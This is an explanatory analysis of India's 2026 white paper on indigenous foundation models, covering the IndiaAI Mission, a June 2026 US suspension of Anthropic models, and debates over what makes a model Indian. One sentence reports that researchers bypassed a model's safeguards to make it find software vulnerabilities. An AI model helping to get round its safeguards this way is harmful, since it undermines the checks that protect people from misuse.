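# India's White Paper on Indigenous Foundation Models

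## What the white paper is and what it says

*Advancing Indigenous Foundation Models* is a white paper on how India is building its own foundation models and on the rules that apply to them. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser to the Government of India released it in mid-March 2026. A foundation model is a large AI model that people can adapt to many jobs, such as translating forms, summarising court judgments and answering questions about crops. Many of the foundation models widely used in India come from abroad.

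The white paper's conclusion sets out three ambitions for India. Its authors, Jain and Thakur, want the country to have a sustainable and competitive capacity to make foundation models, and so to reduce its "structural dependence on external providers", their term for a lasting reliance on outside suppliers of AI models. They want adoption to be inclusive and affordable across Indian languages, regions and sectors, through large models, small models and models that also handle speech or images. They also want India to be a credible contributor to innovation worldwide. They give no measure for any of these ambitions, such as how much dependence would be acceptable or what price would count as affordable.

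### The office, the authors and the series

The Principal Scientific Adviser, a post Ajay Kumar Sood held in January 2026, advises the central government on science and technology. In *Strengthening Science-Policy Interface*, the Adviser's office describes its work as bringing rigorous scientific evidence into policymaking, and lists the National Quantum Mission and an Artificial Intelligence Mission among the initiatives it has developed. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), not the Adviser's office, runs the government's main AI programme.

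Animesh Jain is a senior policy fellow in the office, and Kunal Thakur is a policy analyst there. They thank four people for advice and reviews: Preeti Banzal, an adviser in the same office; Ankush Sabharwal, the founder of CoRover, which makes conversational AI; Sunita Sarawagi, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay; and Mayank Singh, a professor at IIT Gandhinagar.

Three of these four reviewers belong to organisations whose work appears in the text. CoRover makes BharatGPT, a family of small models; IIT Bombay leads BharatGen, a consortium that builds models for many Indian languages; and IIT Gandhinagar has produced a text collection and several test sets. Informed reviewers with no stake would be hard to find in a field this small, and the acknowledgement states that the views are not necessarily those of the reviewers. But people from these organisations did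 review the favourable descriptions of their organisations' projects before publication.

The paper belongs to a series called "Emerging Policy Priorities for India's AI Ecosystem". The web page that carries the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *Artificial Intelligence* overview lists three papers in it:

- December 2025: Jain (2025), in *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure*, argued that India should treat computing power, datasets and models as shared resources, open to small firms and universities as well as to large companies in big cities.
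- January 2026: *Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework* is about building legal and technical safeguards into AI systems from the design stage, as IANS's *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance* reported. A publication list at the Indian Institute of Science gives the authors as Jain, Thakur and Agarwal.
- March 2026: *Advancing Indigenous Foundation Models* takes up both subjects again and applies them to one kind of technology.

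The exact release date of the March paper is uncertain. An agency report in The Tribune on Sunday 15 March, *India eyes foundation model of AI that supports national requirements*, describes it as "released this week". The paper's reference list includes sources consulted as recently as 6 March.

### The vocabulary

Jain and Thakur take their definition of a foundation model from the India AI Governance Guidelines, which MeitY published in November 2025. The guidelines define it as a large AI model, trained on massive amounts of text, images, video and audio, that people can use for many tasks, with or without fine-tuning. The definition has no minimum size. Jain and Thakur add that such a model can work "horizontally", as when one multilingual model serves banks, hospitals and schools, or "vertically" in a single field, as a diagnostic model does in medicine.

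A model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a set of rules for combining them. Training adjusts the parameters. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size, so "105B" after a model's name means it has 105 billion of them.

Training has two stages. In pre-training, developers run the model through an enormous collection of data, most of it unlabelled, meaning that nobody has marked it up with right answers. A text model typically learns by predicting the next piece of a passage. A program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, repeating this over the whole collection. The collection can be so large because the right answers are already in the text. The model learns grammar, facts and habits of reasoning from this process. Pre-training uses most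 of the data and computing power. Fine-tuning is a shorter round on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, which adapts the general model to a task. Jain and Thakur mention the tasks of translation, summarisation, question answering and text classification.

A large language model (LLM) is a foundation model that processes and generates text and usually has tens of billions of parameters or more. The white paper uses the term without defining it. It describes small language models (SLMs) as more focused models that developers can fine-tune for one sector and that typically cost less to run and maintain. It gives no size cut-off, but its examples range from CoRover's half-billion-parameter BharatGPT-mini to a 7-billion-parameter model from the software company Zoho, so "small" means roughly a few billion parameters.

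The difference in cost comes partly from how much memory the models need. CoRover released its 3-billion-parameter model in a format that uses two bytes per parameter, so the parameters take up about 6 gigabytes and fit on a good laptop. At the same precision, a 105-billion-parameter model needs about 210 gigabytes for its parameters alone. An operator would have to spread it over at least three graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and pay for all of them whenever the model is in service.

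Jain and Thakur see large models as a base layer on which developers build and fine-tune small models for particular departments and uses.

A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data, such as text with images, audio or video, while a unimodal model handles only one. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone may download and run on their own machines. Jain and Thakur call this "open-source", a looser term in AI because some people reserve it for releases that also include the training code and information about the training data. Users of an open-weight model do not depend on its maker to keep a service running, but they may know very little about the code and data used to train it.

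### The IndiaAI Mission

Most of the public money described in the paper comes from the IndiaAI Mission, which the Union Cabinet approved in March 2024 with an outlay of ₹10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees) over five years. The Mission is led by MeitY and has seven pillars. The compute pillar gives researchers, startups and public bodies access to processors at subsidised rates. The Innovation Centre supports the development of Indian models, and the datasets platform, AIKosh, collects data and models for others to reuse. The remaining pillars cover applications, skills, finance for startups, and safe and trusted AI. Jain and Thakur deal almost wholly with compute, data and model building, and say little about the other four pillars. The three they cover receive at least half of the Mission's money, with compute alone taking about 44 per cent.

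### Chapter by chapter

In the two-page introduction, Jain and Thakur define foundation models and argue for domestic ones on grounds of language, culture and national autonomy. They also call for small models in agriculture, health, education and small business.

Chapter 2, "Building Indigenous Foundation Models", is an inventory of about five pages. It opens with the teams that the IndiaAI Mission selected, in two rounds, to build models with its support. Jain and Thakur then turn to companies working outside that scheme and to models that several firms launched at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. A section on compute gives the size and price of the shared processor pool and counts of its users. It also covers the conditions the government sets when it buys from private cloud companies, on matters such as where data is held, security, service levels and how a customer can leave. The last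 part covers AIKosh.

Chapter 3, on governance, is the longest at about nine pages. It covers the 2025 governance guidelines, the data protection act, the rules for online platforms, and the dispute over copyright in training data, with comparisons to the European Union, China and Singapore. Roughly half of the chapter is about benchmarks, the standard tests people use to compare models. Jain and Thakur include them because a regulator who wants models to be fair across languages needs some way to measure fairness before setting a threshold.

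The paper has more pages on governing models than on building them, contrary to what its title suggests. It ends with a one-page conclusion, 33 references, an annexe with a table of the twelve teams that the Mission had selected by September 2025, and a list of abbreviations.

### What status the paper has

Newspapers disagreed about what kind of document the white paper was. The Morung Express' *Govt releases white paper on building indigenous AI foundation models*, from the news agency IANS, described it as "outlining a roadmap" and added that India "plans to develop" its own models. The Tribune's report, from the agency ANI, presented the paper's statements about strategic priorities as things "the government has asserted". DT Next's *Indigenous AI push faces governance, accountability challenges* interpreted the paper as a warning that India's plans must face hard legal questions.

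The notice at the front of the paper describes the whole series as "explanatory briefs", meant to highlight priorities and stimulate discussion, and adds that their views "should not be construed as formal policy positions of the office". The December paper and the office's web page contain the same notice. When the January paper came out, IANS cited an official statement that used a similar phrase, "explanatory knowledge documents". The paper has no legal force, does not require any ministry or company to act, and releases no money. In this it differs from many British white papers, which announce legislation the government plans to introduce.

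The text supports the notice, since nearly every figure in it describes something that had already happened or that somebody else had planned. The Cabinet set the Mission's outlay. The processor count dates from December 2025, and the count of datasets on AIKosh from February 2026. The model sizes in the annexe are the teams' own plans, which in BharatGen's case go up to a trillion parameters.

The white paper makes few recommendations, and they are hard to find. Jain and Thakur write that India needs a specific emphasis on small language models with multimodal abilities. They say governance specifications should be broad enough for each sector to interpret in its own way, and organisations should treat training datasets as protected assets, with access controls and a procedure for breaches. They also want more emphasis on finding compelling uses for AI and writing a benchmark for each use.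 These recommendations are sensible, but Jain and Thakur do not say which ministry, regulator or institute should carry them out, or by when.

Like the March paper, Jain's December paper is only explanatory, but it ends with a chapter of "considerations" on partnerships with private firms, the energy and cooling that data centres need, and the slow spread of AI in farming, education, health care and public services. It also sets out an order of work for shared infrastructure, with directories, metadata standards and access protocols first and more ambitious systems for sharing data and computing power later. The March paper has no chapter of considerations and goes straight from benchmarks to the conclusion.

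Jain and Thakur leave out most of what the paper would need to be a roadmap. They set no target for the share of AI use that Indian models should serve, no dates, and no budget beyond the one the Mission already had, and they make no body responsible for the result. They never define "indigenous". They list more than a dozen benchmarks but give no model's score on any of them. They also don't discuss what a government department should do if the Indian model on offer is worse than a foreign one at the same price, a choice many buyers will surely face.

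India's policy is less tentative than the paper. The government is spending money on domestic models, and did so before Jain and Thakur wrote about it. In July 2026 the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw told Parliament that the government had identified 20 proposals for support, 12 for large language models and 8 for small ones, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Government commitments are found in ministers' statements to Parliament and Cabinet approvals, while the white paper is better evidence of how two people in the adviser's office relate the parts of the policy to each other and which parts they thought worth including.

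### Errors in the text

The paper shows signs of hurried editing, and a few of them affect its use as a source. The most awkward is that the PDF's text contains two versions of the annexe's table of teams. The version in the annexe itself has twelve rows and lists Sarvam AI, a startup in Bengaluru, as developing a model of 105 billion parameters. The other version, in the extractable text of the abbreviations page, gives Sarvam's model 120 billion parameters and has only ten rows, omitting the health company Intellihealth and the science company Shodh AI. Anyone who searches the file or uses a program to read it may pick up the wrong version. The figure to use is 105 billion, which agrees with the body of the paper, where Jain and Thakur report the launch of Sarvam-105B, and with what ANI reported from Parliament in July.

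The introduction expands SLM correctly as "small language models" and a few lines later as "supervised learning models". Supervised learning means training on labelled examples and has nothing to do with model size. The list of computer vision benchmarks includes Patram-7B-Instruct, which is a model, not a benchmark. Two consecutive passages on China's privacy law make the same point in nearly the same words, and the copyright section ends with a stray "in Singapore)."

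The references need checking too. The list dates the press release on the Cabinet's approval of the Mission to 6 March 2024, but the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's page dates the approval to 7 March. Two links to government press pages end in a tag that names ChatGPT as the referring site. Somebody probably found those pages through the chatbot, but the tags are not evidence of who wrote the prose. More seriously, Jain and Thakur cite reference 21 for a 2024 ruling in which the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI service liable for images that resembled the character Ultraman, but the entry is an article about the EU's AI Act, so readers will need another source to verify the ruling.

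## Why the paper wants domestic models

Jain and Thakur argue for domestic models in about a page of their introduction. The argument is informal, but it comes down to four premises:

1. Many products run on the same foundation model, so the choices its developers make in design and training carry over to all of them.
2. Foreign models under-represent Indian languages and cultural contexts.
3. Reliance on foreign models limits India's ability to secure transparency, inclusion and alignment with national priorities.
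4. Models that Indian teams train on more diverse data, under Indian rules, would be less biased, more trustworthy and more relevant locally.

From these they conclude that India should invest in its own models, which they call "a strategic priority".

India's White Paper on Indigenous Foundation Models cites a 2021 Stanford University report by Bommasani and colleagues for the claim that choices made in a base model carry over to the products built on it. The claim is hard to dispute. If a bank, a hospital and a school board all build on one model that reads Odia badly, all three products will read Odia badly, and each organisation will have to discover the fault and pay to fix it. But this is true of any base model, whichever country it comes from. If every Indian ministry built on the same two or three domestic models, a fault in one would spread just as far.

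Jain and Thakur give no measurements to show that foreign models under-represent India. Tests in each language can settle whether they do, though each new foreign release can change the answer. The risk Jain and Thakur describe comes from "relying solely on foreign models". This is a reason to have some Indian models alongside the foreign ones, which is a much more modest aim than replacing them.

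Some of the complaints behind the claim about India's limited power are stronger than others. The complaint about transparency is the weakest, since an Indian company can keep its training data as secret as an American one can. Disclosure rules would improve transparency more than Indian ownership would. The complaint about national priorities is stronger. A foreign company decides which requests its model refuses, which languages to improve next and when to retire a version that customers have built on, and an Indian ministry is only one of its many customers.

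Of the paper's premises, the claim that Indian models would do better needs the most support, but the paper gives it the least. Better Indian data should help if other factors are equal, but they rarely are. A small model trained on excellent Hindi and Tamil text can still do worse in those languages than a far larger foreign model. Foreign companies can also train on any Indian data that the government publishes openly.

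Even if all four premises are true, Jain and Thakur need to compare domestic models with other remedies to support their conclusion, and they don't. India could fine-tune foreign open-weight models, pay for better Indian-language data and let anybody train on it, or publish tests that foreign companies would want to do well on. The premises make a good case for spending on data and tests. The case for training whole models in India depends more on the risk that foreign models could become unavailable, which the introduction doesn't mention.

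### What "dependence" covers

Jain and Thakur combine three dangers under the phrase "structural dependence." A hospital in Pune that uses a foreign model over the internet could lose access overnight if the company or its government ended the service. The hospital could keep access but have no say over how the model behaves, for instance if an update made its Marathi worse. Or it could be left with an older model while hospitals elsewhere used a better one.

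The premises are nearly all about how models behave. Carry-over explains why a base model's behaviour matters so much, under-representation is a defect in that behaviour, and reliance on a foreign company makes the defect harder for India to correct. None of the premises concerns a supplier withdrawing a model. Jain and Thakur discuss access in their conclusion, but they mean access to chips, computing capacity and supply chains, which some countries now control more strictly. They don't discuss the danger of being left with older technology, and a "locally relevant" model isn't necessarily as capable as the best models.

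Losing access to foreign models, lacking control over their behaviour and falling behind the best models require different remedies. India can guard against a cutoff with any tolerable model that already runs on machines in the country. To control a model's behaviour, it needs people who can inspect, test and retrain the model, even if they didn't build it. Keeping up with the best models costs far more than either, because those models keep changing. The remedies can also conflict. A department that replaces a strong foreign model with a weaker Indian one gains protection against a cutoff but accepts older technology from the start. That protection is only partial if the Indian model runs on foreign chips.

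### The June 2026 withdrawal

Three months after the white paper came out, the US government showed how a cutoff can happen. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. US Eastern time on Friday 12 June (2:51 a.m. on Saturday in India). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

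The directive treated Indians like all other foreigners, but Americans lost access to the models too. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. The British broadcaster LBC reported that Anthropic had asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Anthropic's older models kept working.

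The US government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The dispute had nothing to do with India, and no Indian customer could have prevented it.

On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, while Anthropic was still working out access for its international cybersecurity partners. The next day Anthropic announced that it had restored both models. Indian users therefore had Fable 5 for three days and then lost it for about nineteen. In practice, access differed between Americans and foreigners only during the few days when some US organisations had Mythos 5 back and their foreign counterparts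 did not.

This episode is strong evidence that a cutoff can happen within hours, but much weaker evidence of how much harm one would do. The model was three days old, so hardly anyone can have built an important service on it, and customers could fall back on the previous one. A hospital network that had run on a single model for two years and then lost every model from that supplier would be far worse off.

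The events also show that where a service runs is different from who controls it, though people often confuse the two. Lakshmi T (2026) describes in *Explained* how Anthropic now serves Indian customers from Amazon machines inside India. Local hosting can help keep data in the country, but it would not have preserved anyone's access in June, because Amazon's instructions covered every region.

The danger remained after 1 July. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the letter lifting the controls reserved the US Commerce Department's right to bring licensing back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

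### How India reacted

The day after the order, The Hindu BusinessLine's *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026) reported that Indian technology leaders saw no direct impact at first but urged companies to treat it as a wake-up call. In Business Today's *Don't confuse access with ownership* (2026), Pratyush Kumar, the chief executive of Sarvam AI, warned people not to "confuse access with ownership" and called the ban "a good instigation" for more people to recognise the need for sovereignty. Sridhar Vembu, the founder of Zoho, wrote that "technology is the ultimate weapon", according to Business Today's *Ultimate weapon* (2026).

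Both men's companies make Indian models, so they had a commercial reason to draw this lesson, but Kumar's distinction is sound. A contract with a model's supplier doesn't protect a paying customer's access if the supplier's own government forbids the service.

Other people wanted much more public money. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, described a proposal for a fund of ₹500 billion a year, about $5 billion. That is about 24 times the IndiaAI Mission's outlay, which averages roughly ₹21 billion a year for all seven of its pillars. Stan also reported that the same alarm had prompted nearly opposite calls for India to embrace open-source and Chinese models, which would not require a new Indian model.

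The government began preparing a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control, Rakshit Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. Meanwhile, S Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, raised the reliability of access to AI technology in Washington, on the sidelines of the Pax Silica Summit, a meeting on AI supply chains. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he said on 25 June, in the news agency ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). He added that the US had indicated to India that access would not be an issue "for trusted partners".

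That assurance has limited value. Krishnan did not say who decides which partners are trusted, or what happens if US policy changes. He gave this assurance of reliable access while the controls were still in force and Indian users had no access. He also said there was broad recognition that no single country can build the entire AI ecosystem. So the ministry that pays for Indian models does not regard them as a substitute for everything foreign.

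### Applications or models

Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the IT services company Infosys, is the best-known advocate of putting applications first. In 2024 he told an audience in Bengaluru that India should not build "one more LLM" and should become the "use-case capital of the world". Business Today's *Why Nandan Nilekani is facing social media heat after US Anthropic curbs* (2026) reported that critics brought up the remark again within a day of the US order.

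Nilekani's position is stronger than the slogan. He helped to create Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, and he cites it and the UPI payment system as proof that India can spread a technology to a billion people. At the AI Impact Summit, he and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that powerful models are not enough without uses that fit local needs, according to *Fireside Conversation*, Digital Watch's summary of their talk. Amodei pointed out that models were improving much faster than businesses were adopting them. If adoption is the bottleneck, money spent getting a working tool into a district hospital will probably do more good than the same amount spent training another model.

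He has also described models as commodities, with plenty to choose from, according to *The Wrong Scale*, a blog post by a product consultant who disagrees with him. Buyers of a commodity don't need to own a factory because they can switch sellers. The June events partly support this. Lakshmi T reported that during the shutdown the AI startup Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and Chinese open-source models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

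The IndiaAI Mission's five-year outlay is a little over $1 billion at the exchange rate implied by Stan's figures. Lakshmi T puts Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion. Although a valuation is not a budget, a company of that size can raise more for a single model than the Mission's whole outlay, which the Mission has to divide among many teams and purposes.

Yadav (2026), in *The fable lesson*, makes the same point about physical resources. A model that could compete with the world's best would need far more computing power than India has, and a domestic chip industry that does not yet exist. Yadav proposes that India instead use its bargaining power, arguing that it is too important a market for any big AI company to lose. India is the largest market for AI users and developers outside the United States and China, and Yadav cites a report in which 41 per cent of Indian workers used AI almost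 every day, against 26 per cent in China and 19 per cent in the United States.

The events of June weaken that view. India was already Anthropic's second-largest market, according to Stan, but that did not protect it. Market size gives India bargaining power over companies, but a government made this decision, citing national security. India's market size may have helped Krishnan get a hearing in Washington, but by then customers had been without Fable 5 for nearly two weeks.

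The strongest argument against domestic training is that India can use open-weight models instead. No foreign government can switch off a model that an Indian organisation has already downloaded. The organisation can also fine-tune it on Indian data, which partly corrects its behaviour. Takshashila Institution's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* (2026), published in the same month as the white paper, reached this conclusion before the US order. The think tank doubts that India can build every layer of AI itself. It instead recommends open source, use cases and the spread of AI through the economy, with India choosing its technology according to its national interest.

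Downloading an open-weight model is a serious alternative for reducing the risks of dependence. The downloaded version is as safe from a cutoff as an Indian model would be. Its users have substantial but incomplete control over its behaviour, because they can retrain it but usually cannot see what data it was trained on. They also get the quality that the world's open-weight developers have reached, at a small fraction of the cost of training a model.

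### The replies

Advocates of domestic models have several answers, and not all of them work equally well against every version of the opposing case.

*The Wrong Scale*, by a consultant who switches freely between American and Chinese coding tools, argues that this is rational for one person but objects to planning for a country in the same way. One reason to agree is that the US government restricted both Anthropic and OpenAI in June, although they compete with each other and a buyer might think of them as independent sources. Buying from three American companies protects a customer against one company's failure or price rise, but not against restrictions by the US government. Diversifying against that risk would require suppliers under different governments, or models already on Indian machines.

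Vivek Raghavan, the other co-founder of Sarvam, makes a broader argument. He had warned of "technological colonisation", and the US restriction lent weight to that warning, according to Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026). In November 2026, he told the Bengaluru Tech Summit that foreign models could make India a "digital colony", as Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported. He compared this with colonial trade, when India exported raw cotton and imported finished cloth. Now, according to Business Today's *India's ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026), he says India exports data and imports intelligence.

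The comparison captures a real worry about who earns the money and who acquires the skills, but it fits some forms of foreign AI better than others. When Indians use an American chatbot, their subscription fees go abroad and their data may too. An Indian hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own servers sends neither abroad. Data also differs from cotton in that India can still use its text and speech recordings after a foreign company has trained on them. Raghavan's warning is therefore a strong argument against renting everything, but a weaker one against using foreign open-weight models. The remaining loss with those models is experience, since engineers who only adapt other people's models may never learn to train one from scratch.

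That experience would matter if the supply of new open models ended. A model's maker can't take back copies that people have downloaded, but it can decline to publish its next model. India could then keep using the models it had, but its technology would gradually become outdated. Many of the open models that developers turned to in June are Chinese, so the supply of newer ones depends on decisions by Chinese companies and the Chinese government, in which India has no say.

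In a note that the agency IANS summarised on 22 June (Prokerala, *India must build foundational AI models to avoid foreign dependence*, 2026), the brokerage Bernstein warned that Indian companies might have to use systems "one or two generations" behind those in the US and China. Even firms with excellent engineers would then struggle against foreign startups with better tools. Bernstein called AI "the next fighter jet", a technology that governments ration for strategic reasons, and said India could not build its future on "borrowed models".

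This is a brokerage's forecast for investors and policymakers, and the summary includes no method for the estimate of one or two generations. The reasoning also has a gap, because domestic models would spare Indian firms this outcome only if they were themselves less than one or two generations behind, and Bernstein says India fell behind partly because it lacks large proprietary datasets. Bernstein's more specific suggestion, that India could build specialised models for healthcare, industry and defence from proprietary data in those sectors, is easier to defend because a foreign company may have no advantage there.

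Some commentators want India to avoid relying on imports without racing to the frontier. Aneja (2026), in *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty*, wants India to show the world how AI can be useful to ordinary people, measure its effects properly and manage its dependence on others strategically. Srinivasan (2026), in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, thinks India need not win the model race but must be a country "that cannot be switched off". That goal would cost much less than matching the best American models, and India could check whether it had met it.

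The evidence so far supports building some kind of domestic capability, and the events of June strengthened that case. Trying to match frontier models is hard to justify on anything like the Mission's budget. Jain and Thakur did not discuss how much of the fallback India should train itself and how much it should download while it still can.

### The plan for critical sectors

By November 2026 the government was considering a stronger measure than subsidies. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported on 9 November, citing unnamed senior officials, that the government was likely to press for the use of Indian models in critical sectors that the state owns and runs, such as defence and aerospace. One official said this could include asking critical central and state government departments to avoid frontier models and agents from non-Indian companies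 completely. This was still a possibility under discussion, and the article reported no order or date for it.

Defence organisations were already developing their own language models for air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. The official said these organisations had also been asked to review how they could use models from the IndiaAI Mission. An air-gapped system cannot call a foreign company's servers, so a ban would change little there unless it also covered foreign open-weight models. Nobody in Washington or Beijing could switch off such a model, so the reason to exclude it would be fear of hidden faults in its behaviour, which needs different evidence from the fear of being cut off.

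A policy of this kind would first need to define "non-Indian". Officials would have to decide whether the term covers a Chinese model that an Indian company has fine-tuned, or an office program from an Indian supplier that sends difficult questions to an American model. Unless they settled the last case, departments could technically comply and still depend on foreign models as much as before.

It would also need evidence that the Indian models are good enough. An official told Business Standard that some had reached up to 80 per cent of the capacity of leading frontier models. The newspaper does not say who measured this, on what tests or against which models, and a single percentage is a poor guide to how well a model would do a particular job. A 20 per cent shortfall may be acceptable in a model that summarises letters but could be dangerous in one that looks for flaws in military software.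 Each department would have to compare models on its own tasks, set a minimum standard and have a procedure for exceptions when no Indian model meets it.

Timing is another difficulty. Several of the teams the Mission selected expect to release their models over the next 12 to 15 months, which would run into early 2028. A complete ban before then would leave departments with few Indian models to choose from and little competition among their makers. Those makers would also need enough computing capacity to serve the government every day, and money to fix faults and update the models for years after release.

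A narrower rule might deal with the danger of June 2026 at less cost. The government could let a department use a foreign model for non-secret work if it keeps an Indian or open-weight replacement ready on machines in India. The department could test the replacement by switching the foreign model off for a day.

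## What counts as an indigenous model

Any policy that favours Indian models needs a way to tell them from foreign ones, and the white paper does not give one. Jain and Thakur apply "indigenous" both to a model that Sarvam AI trained from scratch and to a Hindi model that Tech Mahindra, an IT services company, introduced with the American chip company NVIDIA. They come closest to describing the term in their introduction, which calls for models trained on more diverse data, designed for India's languages and society, and governed under national frameworks. A foreign company's model could meet the first two criteria, and arguably the third if the company followed Indian law.

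The government's use of "indigenous" isn't much more precise. In its call for proposals, IndiaAI asked startups, researchers and entrepreneurs for models "trained on Indian datasets" and described these models as indigenous. That implies an Indian developer and Indian data. IndiaAI's account of the call gives no minimum share of Indian data and no rule on whether a team may start from another developer's model.

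### Six criteria

People who argue about whether a model is Indian usually rely on one of six criteria, and a model can meet some and fail others.

- Who owns the developer. Sarvam AI is an Indian company, and Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that the central government would receive a small holding in return for subsidised computing. Ownership can change after a model's release.
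- Where the training ran. This determines which country's laws applied to the machines and the data on them.
- Whether the developer trained the parameters from scratch, starting from random values, or took another developer's trained parameters and adjusted them.
- Where the data came from. The BharatGen consortium built its 2.9-billion-parameter Param-1 model from scratch, but only 25 per cent of the training data was Indic, according to Analytics India Magazine.
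- Whose chips and software the developer used.
- Who may use the result, and on what terms. In Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*, the MeitY official Abhishek Singh said that developers would earn money from the selected models but the government could use them freely for public good.

The terms of use also caused an argument in 2025. The Morning Context's *Should Sarvam AI open-source its models after getting government support?* reported complaints that Sarvam would receive about ₹220 crore of public support without having to release its model openly. Sarvam later released its 30B and 105B models under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell them.

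### Sarvam-M

Sarvam AI released Sarvam-M in May 2025. The M stands for Mistral, the French company whose 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small was the starting point. According to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M*, the French model was weak in Indian languages and could not handle basic arithmetic in Hindi. So Sarvam collected 3.7 million prompts, translated about a third of them into ten Indian languages, and fine-tuned the model on answers to the prompts.

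Other foreign models helped produce those answers. Sarvam's team compared three models and found that DeepSeek R1, from China, wrote the best answers in formal Indian languages. Some of the generated answers had a political slant. One prompt asked what would have happened if the Democrats had won the 2010 midterm elections in the United States, and the answer turned into a statement about China's principle of non-interference and the good intentions of its Communist Party. The team used Llama, an American model, to find slanted answers, flagged about 0.5 per cent of the total, and replaced them.

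The work raised the score in Indian languages on MILU, a test that draws on Indian examinations, from 0.59 to 0.75. It also raised the score on school mathematics in Indian languages typed in Roman letters from 0.44 to 0.82.

Business Today (2025) reported complaints that Sarvam-M lacked originality, given Sarvam's funding and government mandate. The venture capitalist Deedy Das called it "embarrassing" that people had downloaded the model only 23 times in two days, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam's Indic AI model*.

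The critics were right about Sarvam-M's origin, but Sarvam had not hidden it. *sarvamM* (2025), on the government's AIKosh platform, describes the model as "built on Mistral-Small". The critics were also judging the wrong model, because the one the IndiaAI Mission commissioned took until 2026. The mission had selected Sarvam on 26 April 2025, four weeks before Sarvam-M came out. Sarvam-M has an Indian owner and an open licence, but it fails the from-scratch criterion and only partly meets the data criterion.

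### Sarvam 105B

Sarvam 105B has a much better claim to the label. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* states that the company trained both models from scratch, entirely in India, on computing power from the IndiaAI Mission. The government's press bureau, PIB, went further in *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), describing a platform with "everything developed, deployed, and governed entirely in India", including the computing infrastructure.

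This is accurate about where the work happened but not about what went into it. NVIDIA's customer story, *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People*, lists what the American company supplied: more than 4,096 H100 processors, the network that connects them, datasets, training libraries, and Cloud Functions, a service for running finished models. NVIDIA explained in a technical post that its engineers also helped build the models. In the customer story, Sarvam's chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, praises NVIDIA's platform as "what it takes to build sovereign AI at a national scale."

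The origin of the data is less clear. Sarvam describes its datasets as "curated in-house", which many readers will take to mean that it made them. Puri, in *India Fuels Its AI Mission With NVIDIA*, writes that Sarvam adopted part of NVIDIA's Nemotron datasets. Both statements can be true, because a company can curate data that somebody else produced. Neither company says what share of the data came from NVIDIA.

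This model also caused a public dispute. Within hours of its launch in February 2026, critics on X examined its configuration file, a short list of settings such as the number of layers, and called the model a clone of DeepSeek. Rao (2026), in *Is Sarvam A DeepSeek Clone?*, concedes the resemblance is real. Sarvam acknowledged that it had borrowed from DeepSeek-V3's published design, including a technique that reduces the memory a model needs for long texts.

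But a design only specifies how parameters are arranged, and other developers can use the same design with entirely different parameter values. A configuration file therefore can't show whether Sarvam copied DeepSeek's parameters. The evidence that it didn't comes mainly from Sarvam and NVIDIA, which both have a commercial interest. The claim is still believable, because Sarvam built its own tokeniser, which would make another company's parameters awkward to reuse, and published its parameters, so anyone who suspects copying can compare them with DeepSeek's.

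### Project Indus and Gnani

The origin of Tech Mahindra's Project Indus is harder to establish. On one of its web pages, the company calls it an Indian model "Built from Scratch". In its launch announcement, the company says it scaled the model up from about 1.2 billion to 8 billion parameters and is exploring NVIDIA's Nemotron technology for later versions. But Puri writes that Tech Mahindra had already built the 8-billion-parameter model "with Nemotron".

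NVIDIA uses the name Nemotron for models, datasets, tools and libraries, so Puri's phrase could mean that Indus contains NVIDIA's parameters or only that Tech Mahindra used NVIDIA's tools to generate training text. NVIDIA's *India Enterprises Serve Over a Billion Local Language Speakers* reported that Tech Mahindra was developing an earlier version, Indus 2.0, from NVIDIA's Hindi model, so "from scratch" may describe only the original small model. Tech Mahindra could settle the matter by naming the parameters it started from.

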